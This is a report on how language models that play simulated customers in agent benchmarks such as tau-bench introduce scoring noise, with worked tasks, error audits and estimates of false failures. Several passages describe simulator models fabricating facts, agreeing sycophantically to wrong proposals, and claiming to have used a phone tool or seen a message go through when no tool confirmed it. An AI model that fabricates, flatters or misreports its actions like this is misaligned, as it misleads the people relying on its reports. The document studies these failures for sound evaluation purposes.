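# User-simulator errors as a source of noise in agentic benchmarks

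## How does a benchmark with a simulated customer work?

An agentic benchmark is a standard test for AI systems that carry out tasks such as looking up records, calling software tools and changing data. Many of the jobs that companies want to give these systems involve dealing with a customer, such as a shopper who wants a refund or a traveller who wants to change a flight. In many benchmarks, a second language model plays the customer. It receives a short description of the customer and what they want, then talks with the system being tested. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the system made the right changes to the data.

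The model playing the customer also makes mistakes. It may invent an order number, drop a condition it should have insisted on, or end the conversation with a request still open. Because the checking program looks only at the outcome, it can record a failure against a system that did nothing wrong. These errors add noise to the scores people use to compare AI systems. Nearly all measurements of the problem come from τ-bench (tau, for Tool-Agent-User) and its successors, a family of customer-service benchmarks published by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents.

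### The parts of a task

A task in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) has four parts: an agent, a database, a user simulator and a grader. By design, the agent and the user simulator each see only part of this setup.

The agent, which is the AI system under test, starts with a policy and a set of tools. The policy is a few pages of company rules in plain English, and the tools are small Python functions that read from the database or write to it. Seven of the 15 retail tools can write. The code enforces some of the company's rules. For example, if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules appear only in the policy, and the agent can break them without any warning. An airline agent, for instance, has to work out for itself how many bags the customer must pay for.

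The database holds the fictional company's records, which in the retail domain cover 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can access these records only through its tools, and the user simulator has no access to them.

The user simulator is the language model that plays the customer. Its system prompt contains the task instruction, a text that gives the customer's identity, wishes and conditions and is hidden from the agent. The user simulator receives only the agent's messages, not its tool calls. Any capable language model can fill this role, and the one chosen is called the user model. Yao and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

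The grader is a short program with an answer key. The key lists the database changes a correct agent would make and, for some tasks, information the agent has to give the customer.

Yao and colleagues treat a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making by someone who cannot see the full state of the world. The state, S = S_db ⊗ S_user, combines the contents of the database with the user simulator's instruction and the conversation so far. At each step the agent either makes a tool call, which acts on the database, or sends a message to the simulated customer. Tool calls are deterministic, so the same call on the same database always gives the same result. The customer's replies are stochastic because each one is a fresh sample from a language model. Apart from the agent, the user simulator is therefore the only part of the test that can behave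 differently from one attempt to the next.

### One run, from the first message to the stop marker

A run is one complete conversation on one task. Yao and colleagues illustrate their design with a retail customer called Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest available versions. The retail policy allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. Under her task instruction, if only one is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know the amount for each.

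Almost every sentence of that instruction rules out a different outcome. Her name and postcode let the agent find her account. She has to mention both requests together, because an agent that heard only about the exchange might make it immediately and use up the one change allowed on the order. Her preference for the larger saving means she should choose the return, which saves her $54.04, the price of the bottle, over the exchange, which saves $41.64. Only the last sentence, that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief", is there just to add colour.

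A correct run goes roughly as follows. The user simulator opens with the two requests. The retail policy, which *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reprints in full, requires the agent to establish who the customer is by email address or by name and postcode. The agent then reads the order, looks up the available versions of the pet bed and the chair, and works out the two savings. It explains that only one change is possible and gives both figures. The user simulator picks the return. The policy also requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it, so one more exchange follows. Then the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number, and the credit card to be refunded. It reports that the return is under way and offers further help.

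At this point the user simulator should send the stop marker, a reserved string built around the word STOP. The software then closes the conversation and starts the grader. The user simulator therefore controls when a run ends. The agent cannot prolong the conversation after that, and the software does not check whether every request in the task instruction has come up. A run also ends if it reaches a set limit, which was 30 agent actions in the original experiments, according to *Τ bench*, a reference page about the benchmark on systems-analysis.ru.

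The prompt that Barres and colleagues published for the 2025 version gives the user simulator three markers: one for a customer whose goal has been met, one for a customer whom the agent has transferred to a human, and one for a situation that the task instruction does not cover. The simulator must also treat anything missing from its instruction as unknown and hold back details until the agent asks for them.

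### Why the exact words matter

When the run is over, the grader computes a reward:

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is either 0 or 1. The first, r_action, is 1 if the end state of the database, when the conversation stops, is identical to the one correct answer. The steps the agent took to reach that state don't affect r_action, so it can read any number of records and word its messages in any way. The second factor, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain every required piece of information. For Mei Davis these are the strings "54.04" and "41.64", and the grader searches for exactly those characters, so an agent that rounded the second figure to $42 would fail. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a run fails if either is 0, and there is no partial credit.

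Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 is necessary for success but may not be sufficient. An agent that returned the bottle without waiting for the customer's yes would break the policy but still pass. They accept this because the check is quick and needs no human judgement. Later versions and re-implementations check success differently. One re-implementation, *Tau2* in Inspect Evals (a library of tests from the UK government), also uses a language model in the airline domain to judge whether the agent met goals that the task states in words.

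The answer key is fixed before the conversation starts, so it is right only if the simulated customer wants what the task instruction describes and communicates it. Otherwise, an agent can do what the customer asks and still fail. Suppose the user simulator is told that Mei Davis can have only one change and picks the exchange. A good agent carries out the exchange, which leaves the database in the wrong state, and r_action is 0. The order can't be changed again, so a correction in the next message can't repair the run. Now suppose the simulator mentions only the bottle. The agent returns it, which is the correct change to the database, but has no reason to work out what an exchange would have saved, so r_output is 0.

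Yao and colleagues recognized that an ambiguous instruction can change a task's end state from one run to the next. For example, if an instruction omits the preferred payment method, the user simulator may choose different cards in different runs. To remove such ambiguities, they drafted an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and tightened the wording, repeating this until they could find no ambiguity. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those on which the agent seldom or never succeeded. This procedure is good at finding instructions that permit two end states. It is less effective at catching a user simulator that occasionally departs from a clear instruction, because a task that fails only occasionally still has a high enough success rate to escape inspection.

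The Mei Davis instruction contains no payment preference. The policy, as Barres and colleagues reprint it, requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The credit card in the answer key is therefore the only correct destination if she has no gift card on file or if the user simulator does not ask for one.

Each run affects the published score. The airline domain has 50 tasks, so in a single pass each run counts for two percentage points. The retail domain has 115 tasks, so each run counts for slightly less than one percentage point.

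### Why no two runs are the same

A language model writes one word fragment at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely candidate, and at 1.0 it draws in proportion to the probabilities. Yao and colleagues ran the user simulator at 1.0, so Mei Davis may give her postcode in the first message on one run and only when the agent asks for it on the next. Small differences like these change what the agent reads and how it replies, so after a few turns two runs of the same task can be quite different conversations.

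The simulated customer's wording deliberately varies between runs of the same task. A deployed agent will meet the same request phrased in many ways, and Yao and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent can handle all of them. They therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. The design depends on an assumption they state in passing, that the variations are "diverse yet faithful", meaning that the wording changes but the customer's wishes stay the same.

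Barres and colleagues later set the temperature to 0 for both the agent and the user simulator to make the output more predictable, but runs still differed. The share of tasks that an agent solved in every run fell as the number of runs rose, which could not have happened if the runs had been identical.

### Why a language model plays the customer

Researchers were testing dialogue systems with other kinds of customer long before τ-bench. Yao and colleagues sort the earlier work into collections of recorded conversations, simulators that follow hand-written rules or a symbolic specification, and live tests with paid crowd workers. A recording is useful only while the agent under test behaves like the agent in the recording. If it asks a question that the recorded agent didn't, the transcript has no reply. A rule-based customer can answer only the questions its designer foresaw, and usually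 in stock phrases.

Paid testers can respond to anything, but a benchmark needs too many conversations for them to be practical. Checking 115 retail tasks took 4,600 conversations, 40 for each task, before anyone had compared two agents. A language model can play the customer for a few cents per conversation. With GPT-4.1 in both roles, Barres and colleagues paid an average of $0.059 per task for the user simulator and $0.086 for the agent, and about $40 for one run of every task in three domains. These 2025 prices do not apply to agents that write long chains of reasoning. According to Inspect Evals, an evaluation on the airline domain alone may use some 60 million tokens (word fragments) with GPT-5 nano, a small model, although most of these are text that the model re-reads from a cache.

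The designers gave up certainty about the customer, because a language model can invent a flight number or forget a budget and a script cannot. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) partly returns to scripts in its banking tasks, the newest domain in the family. It uses conditional rules to fix the customer's behaviour at the decisive moments and lets the model improvise between them. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one of them has turned up in a jacket pocket.

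### The versions, and some relatives

τ-bench appeared in June 2024 with retail and airline domains. τ²-bench followed in June 2025 and added telecom, a domain of phone faults in which the customer also has tools and must, for example, turn off airplane mode when the agent asks. Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026. It added a banking domain, in which the agent must search 698 documents for the rules and even for some of its tools. It also added a voice version, *τ-Voice*, with a simulated caller who can interrupt, and corrected older tasks. Many of the corrections came from outside audits, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement. Results from different versions are therefore not interchangeable, even when the domain has the same name.

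| Domain | Since | Tasks | Can the customer use tools? | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 2024 | 115 | No | Yao and colleagues |
| Airline | 2024 | 50 | No | Yao and colleagues |
| Telecom | 2025 | 114 | Yes, 30 of them | Barres and colleagues |
| Banking | 2026 | 97 | Yes, in some tasks | Shi and colleagues |

The first paper used GPT-4 as the user model, and the second used GPT-4.1. The user model can be older than the agent being tested. When Inspect Evals published results for GPT-5, the simulated customer was still GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Their table names both models, as it should, because the score depends on both.

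Other benchmarks also simulate the user. ToolSandbox (2024) tests how well an agent uses tools whose effects carry over from one step to the next. IntellAgent (2025) generates its test conversations automatically from a graph of policy rules. *KnowSim* (2026) simulates users who come to an assistant to learn something, and compares them with human participants. On a set of mathematics questions, the humans continued for 8.6 turns on average, while two simpler simulators stopped after 3.1 because the simulated user expressed satisfaction so early.

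## What mistakes does the simulated customer make, and how do they change the result?

A user-simulator error can cause a false failure, where the grader fails an agent that did nothing wrong. It can also cause a false pass, by removing the hard part of the task or ending the run before the agent reaches it. The result depends on both the kind of mistake and the task, so the same mistake can cause a false failure on one task and a false pass on another.

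### The Ivan Hernandez task

Barres and colleagues' appendix includes a retail task that shows most of these effects. The customer, Ivan Hernandez, wants to know when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel only the air purifier. If the agent can't cancel a single item, he wants to cancel the whole order and have the refund put on a gift card. If the refund can't go to a gift card, he doesn't want to cancel at all. The instruction also lists what he doesn't know, including the shipping status, whether the shop allows either request, and his own email address.

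Under the retail policy, the agent may change a pending order's address, payment method or product options, "but nothing else", so it cannot remove one item. It may cancel the whole order, but the refund goes to the original payment method. If Ivan paid by credit card or PayPal, the agent has to refuse to refund him to the gift card, Ivan has to drop his request, and the order should stay unchanged.

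That end state is an inference from the policy, because Barres and colleagues print neither the order's payment record nor the answer key. If Ivan had paid with a gift card, the order should end up cancelled, and several of the effects described below would reverse. But his last condition would then have no purpose, so the correct end state is more likely an unchanged order.

On this reading, a correct agent changes nothing in the database. It must still find Ivan's account from his name and postcode, look up the order, refuse to cancel the purifier alone, and tell him where the money would go before cancelling anything. The database check covers none of these steps, and an agent that stopped after the greeting would leave the order in the same state.

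### How researchers classify the errors

Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation and check whether every customer turn followed the simulator's general guidelines and the task instruction, used any customer tools correctly, and was natural and consistent. They called an error critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task and benign if it did not. Shi and colleagues used the same split for the banking tasks. Their examples of critical errors are invented verification details, contradictory conditions, and wishes that depart from the customer's goal.

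This split singles out only the errors that make a task unsolvable. An error that makes a task easier counts as benign, even if it lets a weak agent pass.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) graded the simulated customer separately from the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight yes-or-no criteria for each of 375 tasks, based on the hidden instruction and the simulator's guidelines. It then applied them to conversations between seven user models and one fixed agent, GPT-5.5. The table below matches the four families of criteria to the error types that Barres and colleagues found in retail, airline and telecom conversations. The effects in the last column follow from how the grader works.

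| Error | Name in Barres and colleagues | Family in Jain and Sandhu | Usual effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Ungrounded reference | Groundedness | Often none, otherwise a false failure |
| Dropped or altered condition | Missing constraint | Mostly goal deviation | False failure |
| Consent to a wrong proposal | No separate name | Goal deviation | False failure |
| Leak | No separate name | Premature disclosure | False pass, or none |
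| Premature ending | Premature termination | Goal deviation | False failure if a change was due, false pass if none was |
| Failure to end | None | None | None, or a false failure |
| Misuse of the customer's tools | No separate name | Groundedness, missed information | False failure |

Barres and colleagues also have a category for breaches of the rules on turn-taking and dialogue flow. These were the most common errors in both retail (11 of 20) and airline (19 of 47), but the agent could usually recover from them.

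### Invented facts

A user simulator may fill a gap in its instruction with something plausible, as language models tend to do, even though the prompt forbids it. In a transcript published by Yao and colleagues, the agent asks a customer, Mei Kovacs, for her email address. Her instruction contains only a user ID and a postcode, so the simulator turns the user ID into an address. The error does no harm, because when the agent finds no customer with that address, it asks for her name and postcode instead. A simulated Ivan could make up an email address in the same way, with the same result.

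Many invented facts are harmless because the agent can check them against the database. Barres and colleagues found that 2 of the 20 retail errors and 15 of the 47 airline errors were of this kind, and judged them usually benign.

The risk is greater with facts that only the customer can supply. In the original airline policy, a customer with travel insurance can cancel an economy ticket for health or weather reasons. Suppose the task instruction says the customer has simply changed their mind, but the user simulator adds that they are ill. A correct agent would then cancel the booking, and the run would fail because the booking is still in place in the answer key.

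In voice tests, a wrong fact can also reach the agent because a synthetic voice garbles something the language model got right, such as a confirmation code. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test for voice agents, therefore checks the simulated caller's audio as well as its behaviour. Speech errors accounted for less than 4% of the conversations that had to be rerun. In almost all the rest, the caller had drifted from the assigned goal.

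### Dropped and altered conditions

Suppose the simulated Ivan asks to cancel the whole order but forgets the gift card. The agent lists the details as the policy requires, including a refund to his credit card, and asks him to confirm. Ivan says yes, and the agent cancels the order. The agent made no mistakes, but the run fails because the order should have stayed open.

Barres and colleagues attribute most critical errors in the airline domain to missing conditions, and most of those in retail to missing conditions or premature endings. In an airline conversation they print, the customer is instructed to ask for a human agent if the outbound trip is unavailable. The agent reports that one of the outbound flights has no economy seats left and offers to look for others. The simulator accepts the offer, says thank you and sends the stop marker in one message. This ends the conversation before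 the agent can search, and the simulator never asks for a human agent.

Omissions are a problem outside customer service too. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) tests agents that answer questions from databases of patient records, and reruns conversations in which the simulated user made an error. The most common reason for a rerun, at 41.8%, was that the user ended the conversation without giving a specific detail. An agent that isn't given a date range or a drug name can only answer a broader question than the one in the answer key.

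Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, offer an explanation for such errors. They ran τ-bench with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, up to five times per task, and had people read the conversations. One of their four error classes is "user instruction hallucination", in which the simulated customer departs from the task instruction. They say this typically happens late in a conversation and give two causes. The first is that language models follow an instruction less reliably as the text after it grows, especially when later messages conflict with it. The second is context drift, in which the model relies increasingly on the latest messages, or on whatever reply is most likely in general, and less on the original request.

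This explanation fits Ivan's case well. His gift-card condition matters only at the end of the conversation, after several exchanges about shipping and cancellation, when the latest message is a polite request to confirm.

The length of the conversation explains the paper's own example less well. In its run of the Mei Davis task, the simulator asks for "cheaper" versions of the pet bed and the chair instead of the cheapest ones, and it makes this mistake in its first message. Paraphrase is a more likely cause. In the prompt they later published, Barres and colleagues tell the simulator to put its instruction into its own words, and a small change of wording can alter a condition.

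The altered word also doesn't seem to have decided the result. The agent offered a pet bed that saved $14.18 and a chair that saved $27.46, and the total of $41.64 matches the answer key's figure for the cheapest versions. The agent then returned the water bottle, which was the one correct change to the database, and its attempt at the exchanges was rejected with an error, so the database ended up right. But the two amounts the agent had to state are missing from the printed conversation. The agent never told the customer that only one of the two changes was possible, so nothing prompted the simulator to ask for the comparison. The simulator made a mistake, but the agent caused the failure. Finding an error in a failed run is therefore not enough to show that the error caused the failure.

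### Consent to a wrong proposal

A simulated customer can state its wishes correctly and then agree to something else. The clearest published case comes later in the Mei Kovacs conversation that Yao and colleagues print. She wants to exchange her desk lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent presents a black lamp with medium brightness for $135.24 and a silver one with low brightness for $143.02, and says both match her preferences. Her current lamp has medium brightness, so only the silver one is less bright.

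The simulator picks the black lamp. The agent then lists the old and new lamps one above the other, both with medium brightness, and asks for a yes or no. The simulator says yes. Because the policy allows only one exchange per order, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

Yao and colleagues count this run as an agent failure because the agent did not find the one lamp that met the request. Later in the paper they use it as an example of the simulator's limits, because the customer approved the black lamp without checking it. Both descriptions are accurate. The agent should never have offered the black lamp, but a customer who compared it with the silver one would have turned it down. If the simulator had picked the silver lamp from the same list, the run would have passed.

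They add that real customers also approve things without checking, and that a good agent should be able to cope with this. That is reasonable to expect of a product, but harder to defend in a test with a single correct end state, since an agent cannot protect a customer from a choice it doesn't know is wrong.

The likely cause is that language models trained to be helpful assistants, as most are, tend to agree with the person they are talking to. A user simulator is usually one of these models with a different prompt. The retail policy requires the agent to ask for an explicit yes before every change, so each time the most natural reply is also the one that commits the customer to the change.

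This kind of mistake is particularly easy to make in Ivan's task. The agent correctly explains that it can refund only to his credit card and asks whether he still wants to cancel. The simulator is instructed to decline. If it accepts the credit card refund instead, the agent fails the task even though it followed the customer's clear request and the policy.

Jain and Sandhu provide the best evidence on whether the customer's mistakes raise or lower the agent's pass rate. They found 134 goal deviations, in which the customer accepted a forbidden or insufficient outcome, abandoned its goal or stopped too early. For each combination of user model and domain with enough cases, they compared the agent's pass rate in runs with and without a deviation. On average, it was 51.5 percentage points lower in runs with one. The deviations may not explain the whole gap, because hard tasks and bad proposals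 from the agent can lead the customer to deviate and also make failure more likely. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that these errors mostly produce failures.

### Leaks

In a leak, the user simulator tells the agent something the agent was meant to find out or ask for. Jain and Sandhu give an example from a telecom task, where the customer's opening message includes "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number before the agent has asked who he is. Their classification also includes more serious leaks, in which the customer anticipates the agent's diagnosis or recites the whole instruction.

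Reciting the whole instruction would spoil Ivan's task. He might open by saying that he wants to cancel the purifier, or the whole order if that isn't possible, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. The agent could then check the order against the policy and tell him that neither option is available. In the intended conversation, the agent has to raise the subject of the refund itself. A careless agent would cancel the order before mentioning the credit card, and would fail. If Ivan states his gift card condition at the start, the same agent is likely to pass.

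Leaks probably happen because assistant models also tend to give a full answer straight away, although the simulator is prompted to do the opposite. *From Conversation to Query Execution* classifies revealing every goal at once as a breach of conversational style, along with using phrases that sound like an AI.

Jain and Sandhu found 480 failures of premature disclosure, more than in any other family of failures, but the effect on passes was small. The agent's pass rate was 4.3 percentage points lower on average in runs with a leak, while the median effect was a gain of 3.3 points, and the direction varied between user models and domains. Leaks had a clearer effect on the conversation. Among successful runs, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer leaked information. This suggests that leaks make the agent's work easier, but it does not show that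 they produce many false passes. Jain and Sandhu tested only GPT-5.5, a capable agent that may have passed most of these tasks without help. A weaker agent would have more to gain from leaks.

Even when the simulator breaks no rule, the amount of information it volunteers can affect the result. In another conversation that Yao and colleagues print, a customer called Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The simulator mentions "a couple of exchanges" but describes only the keyboard at first. The agent exchanges it immediately, which uses up the one exchange the order allows, so the thermostat request fails. Yao and colleagues reasonably blame the agent, because the policy required it to collect all the items before acting. But the agent might well have succeeded if the simulator had named both items in its first message.

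### The three end markers

The simulator can misuse each of the three markers that end a conversation.

The simulator can send the stop marker before its goal has been met. In one retail run that Barres and colleagues print, the agent asks the customer to confirm that a list of changes to an order is complete. The simulator confirms and asks the agent to proceed, but adds the stop marker to the same message. The conversation closes before the agent can make the changes, so the run fails. Three of the 20 retail errors were of this kind.

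One likely reason the simulator ends the conversation too early is that it can only tell from the agent's messages whether an action has been completed. Saying yes is the last thing the customer has to do, and a model that doesn't distinguish agreeing to an action from its completion may treat that yes as the end of the task. *From Conversation to Query Execution* attributes 19.5% of its reruns to users who ended the conversation before giving all the necessary information.

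In Ivan's task the same mistake helps the agent. The simulator asks when the order will arrive, the agent replies that it has not shipped yet, and the simulator thanks the agent and stops. The order is unchanged, which is the correct end state, so the agent passes without ever being asked to cancel anything. An agent that would have cancelled the order against Ivan's wishes also passes. This can happen in any task where the correct outcome is a refusal.

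In all eight errors that Barres and colleagues found in telecom conversations, the simulator sent the transfer marker before the agent had transferred the customer to a human. They classed three of the eight as critical. In the example they print, the agent asks whether the customer would like a transfer, and the simulator says yes and sends the marker, which ends the conversation before the agent can call the transfer tool. The timing matters only if the task requires a transfer.

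**Out of scope.** When the agent asks about something the task instruction doesn't cover, the simulator has to decide whether to say "I don't know" or send this marker, which ends the conversation. Ivan's task could force this choice. The policy requires a reason for any cancellation, either "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake", and his instruction gives neither. If the agent asks for the reason before it mentions the refund, the simulator might pick one, say it doesn't know, or send the marker. If it sends the marker, the run ends with the order unchanged, and the agent passes without facing the difficult question. In a task that required a change to the database, the same marker would cause a false failure. Barres and colleagues do not list misuse of this marker among the common errors in any of the three domains.

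A simulator can also fail to end the conversation. Neither Barres and colleagues nor Jain and Sandhu list this as a separate error, perhaps because it often does no harm. An extra round of thanks, for example, doesn't change the database. It can do harm when the customer should be finished but keeps asking for things. Ivan is supposed to give up once he hears that a gift card is impossible, but a model that tends to continue until a request succeeds may keep bargaining. With each further exchange, the simulator might accept the credit card after all, or the run might reach its length limit before the agent has finished its work.

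### Misuse of the customer's tools

In telecom tasks, the simulator is instructed to use its phone tools only when the agent asks, to take one action at a time, and to base its replies on what the tool returns. The agent cannot see the phone and depends on the customer's reports, so a false report can mislead even a perfect agent.

Jain and Sandhu include two such reports, both from the user model Gemma-26B. In one, the agent is trying to repair picture messaging. The customer says that the message has gone through and describes the progress bar reaching the end, but no tool result confirmed this, and the last relevant check had returned a failure. If the agent believes the customer and stops there, picture messaging still doesn't work and the run fails.

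In the other, the customer says it is turning off airplane mode and has waited a moment, but it never calls the tool, and the phone's status afterwards still shows airplane mode on. The agent passed this run anyway. Jain and Sandhu don't explain why, but a later step may have fixed the setting, or the final check may not have depended on it.

The cause is probably the same as for other invented facts. In ordinary text, a person asked to press a button usually says they have pressed it, and a language model can write this without taking the action. The opposite mistake, using a tool before the agent asks, would help the agent by doing part of its diagnosis.

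A program can detect some tool errors without interpreting the conversation. Jain and Sandhu compared the customer's tool calls with the changes each telecom task required, and found that the customer had missed at least one change in 54 of 658 runs. In 23 of those 54, the simulator had passed every criterion the language-model judge applied, so a count of customer errors that relies on such a judge will miss some.

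## How many recorded failures does the simulated customer cause?

Critical errors by the simulated customer could account for at most about 46% of the failures in retail, 30% in airline, 9% in telecom and 3% in banking. These upper limits are calculated from small samples checked by human annotators. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent in the first three domains, while a newer model played the customer in banking. The limits differ partly because the customer made errors more often in some domains, and partly because the agents failed much more often in some domains for reasons unrelated to the customer.

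### What the human audits counted

Barres and colleagues published their audit in June 2025. They first corrected the benchmark's code and written tasks so that annotators would not blame the simulator for a contradiction in its instruction. Two annotators then checked the full record of messages and tool calls in each conversation against the simulator's guidelines and the task instruction. They could also see a description of any customer tools.

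Shi and colleagues audited the banking domain in March 2026. For each of the 97 tasks, they randomly drew two conversations from different agents. Two annotators with customer service experience then labelled every customer message.

| Domain | User model | Conversations | Critical errors | All errors | 95% interval for critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4.1 | 100 | 13 (13%) | 47 (47%) | 8–21% |
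| Retail | GPT-4.1 | 50 | 6 (12%) | 20 (40%) | 6–24% |
| Telecom | GPT-4.1 | 50 | 3 (6%) | 8 (16%) | 2–16% |
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 194 | 4 (2%) | Not given | 1–5% |

The last column shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with each count, using the Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples.

The original table lists three critical errors in telecom, but according to its caption, annotators reported none. Three is probably correct, because the paper's introduction also gives a rate of 6% and its appendix prints one of the errors, labelled as critical.

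Most of the errors were benign. In retail, 14 of the 20 left the task solvable, so the 40% total is a poor measure of how many results the customer changed. Only the critical errors matter for that question, and even their count may overstate the number of affected runs, because Barres and colleagues counted errors and don't specify whether one conversation could contribute two. If two of the six critical retail errors came from the same conversation, only five runs were affected.

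The rate in banking is clearly lower than in airline or retail, since the intervals don't overlap. Two things changed at once, and either could have lowered the rate. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 with a low reasoning setting, which they had found to make few critical errors, and the banking tasks partly script the customer's behaviour.

Audits of other benchmarks use different units, which can make their simulated customers look more or less reliable than they are. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of tool-using agents that can consult a simulated user, reports a manual review of 312 of that user's replies, of which 4 (1.3%) were incorrect. The rate per conversation would be higher. If errors occurred independently, about 12% of conversations with ten customer replies would contain at least one error, benign or not.

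The meaning of "critical" can also vary. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, uses a language model to label errors. It separates critical errors that hindered the agent from those that helped it, for example by giving away information and making the task too easy, but its charts combine the two into a single "critical" category. Such a combined rate cannot be converted into a number of failures, because some of the errors lead to passes.

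### From an error rate to a share of failures

A critical-error rate of 12% is a share of all conversations, including the ones the agent passed, so it can't be read as the share of failures that the customer caused.

In retail, the GPT-4.1 agent passed 74% of its runs, so out of every 100 runs it failed 26. About 12 of the 100 contained a critical error. If all 12 ended in failure, they make up 12 of the 26 failures, or 46%. In general, where c is the critical-error rate and P is the agent's recorded pass rate:

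largest possible share of failures = c / (1 − P)

The same calculation gives at most 13 out of 44 failures in airline, where the agent passed 56% of runs, and 6 out of 66 in telecom, where it passed 34%. The telecom customer made about half as many critical errors as the retail customer, but its largest possible share of failures is a fifth as big. The rest of the difference comes from the agent failing more telecom tasks, which makes the customer's errors a smaller share of the total.

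| Domain | Agent's pass rate | Critical-error rate | Largest possible share of failures | Same limit across the 95% interval | Share if errors strike at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 74% | 12% | 46% | 22–92% | 39% |
| Airline | 56% | 13% | 30% | 18–48% | 19% |
| Telecom | 34% | 6% | 9% | 3–25% | 3% |

These limits depend on two assumptions. The first is that every critical error leads to a recorded failure. This is nearly true by definition, but a conversation that breaks off early can still leave the database in the correct state, as happened in the Ivan Hernandez task.

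The second assumption is that the audited conversations are typical of the runs behind the published pass rates. They come from the same pairing of GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1, which partly supports the assumption, but Barres and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. If they picked conversations that looked troublesome, the true error rate would be lower.

Even if both assumptions hold, the limit is higher than the share of failures the customer caused. Some runs with a critical error would have failed anyway, because the agent also made a mistake or would have made one later. Counting only spoiled runs, those in which the customer's error decided the result, requires estimating how the agent would have done with a better customer.

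A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose critical errors strike at random, so that they are no more common in runs the agent would have failed than in runs it would have passed. Let q be the agent's pass rate with a customer that makes no critical errors. The recorded pass rate is then:

P = (1 − c) × q

For retail, q is 0.74 / 0.88, or about 84%. The agent would therefore have passed about 10 of the 12 runs with a critical error, and these 10 runs are 39% of the 26 failures. The last column of the table gives the result for each domain.

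The simulated customer and the agent probably tend to make mistakes on the same tasks, because an instruction with many conditions gives the customer more to forget and the agent more to get wrong. If so, the agent would have failed more of the affected runs anyway, and the true share of failures caused by the customer would be lower than the share in the last column.

Agents fail the banking tasks mostly because the tasks are hard. The best agent that had to search for the rules failed 74.5% of its runs, and a critical-error rate of 2% for the simulated customer could explain at most about 3% of those failures. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best one still passed only 39.7% of its runs, and the same error rate could explain little more than 3% of its failures.

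### What samples of this size can support

The retail estimate is based on six errors, so two fewer would have given a rate of 8% and two more a rate of 16%. The 95% interval, 6% to 24%, is wide enough to change the conclusion. The simulated customer's errors could explain at most 22% of the agent's retail failures at the low end of that interval and at most 92% at the high end.

These counts do make a critical-error rate of 1% or 2% in retail very unlikely, so GPT-4.1's mistakes as a customer were not rare. The airline sample is twice as large and supports the same claim more firmly, but the domain has only 50 tasks, so the 100 conversations must include repeats. A task that causes a customer error once may well cause one again, so these conversations carry less information than 100 unrelated ones would, and the true interval is somewhat wider than 8% to 21%.

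The samples are too small to compare critical errors between retail and telecom. Barres and colleagues attribute the telecom customer's greater reliability to its tools, which limit what it can do and show it what has happened. In 50 conversations each, the retail customer made 20 errors of all kinds and the telecom customer made 8, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But only six of the retail errors and three of the telecom errors were critical. If nine errors fell at random across the two samples, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. The evidence that tools make the customer more reliable therefore comes mainly from errors that don't affect the result.

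### Starting from the failures

Another approach is to assign responsibility for each failed run. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, did this by hand for 45 failed retail runs with a simulated customer, as part of a comparison between simulated customers and real people. They attributed 22 failures to the agent, 18 to the customer, 1 to both and 4 to other causes. The customer's share is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 27% to 55%.

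That is reassuringly close to the 39% and 46% from the retail audit, given how different the two methods are, but the agents and the mix of tasks also differed. *Lost in Simulation* used GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-4.1, and took its 18 tasks in equal numbers from six levels of difficulty, so very hard tasks were more common than in the full retail set. The agent passed about half of its runs with a simulated customer. If the 45 failures are representative, the customer caused a failure in about 20% of all runs, compared with a critical-error rate of 12% in the audit. The shares match partly because *Lost in Simulation* had higher rates of both customer errors and failures than the audit.

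Attributing a failure to the customer is also a looser judgement than calling an error critical. When real people played the customer, Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62% of the failures to the customer, so some of what counts as the customer's fault is ordinary misunderstanding that a deployed agent would also have to handle. The 40% is the share of failures the customer contributed to, including any that would still have happened if a person had replaced the language model.

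### User models from 2026

Newer models may play the customer better than GPT-4.1. The closest things to an audit of these models on retail and airline tasks are two studies that used language models for some or all of the labelling.

In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated τ-bench into Japanese, repaired tasks they found faulty, and ran every task three times. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 played the customer. They chose it because it distorted the results least among the several recent models they compared. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then attributed each failed run to the agent, the customer or the evaluation itself.

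| Agent | Domain | Runs | Failures | Attributed to the customer | Share of failures | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Airline | 150 | 16 | 5 | 31% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2 | Retail | 342 | 63 | 36 | 57% | 11% |
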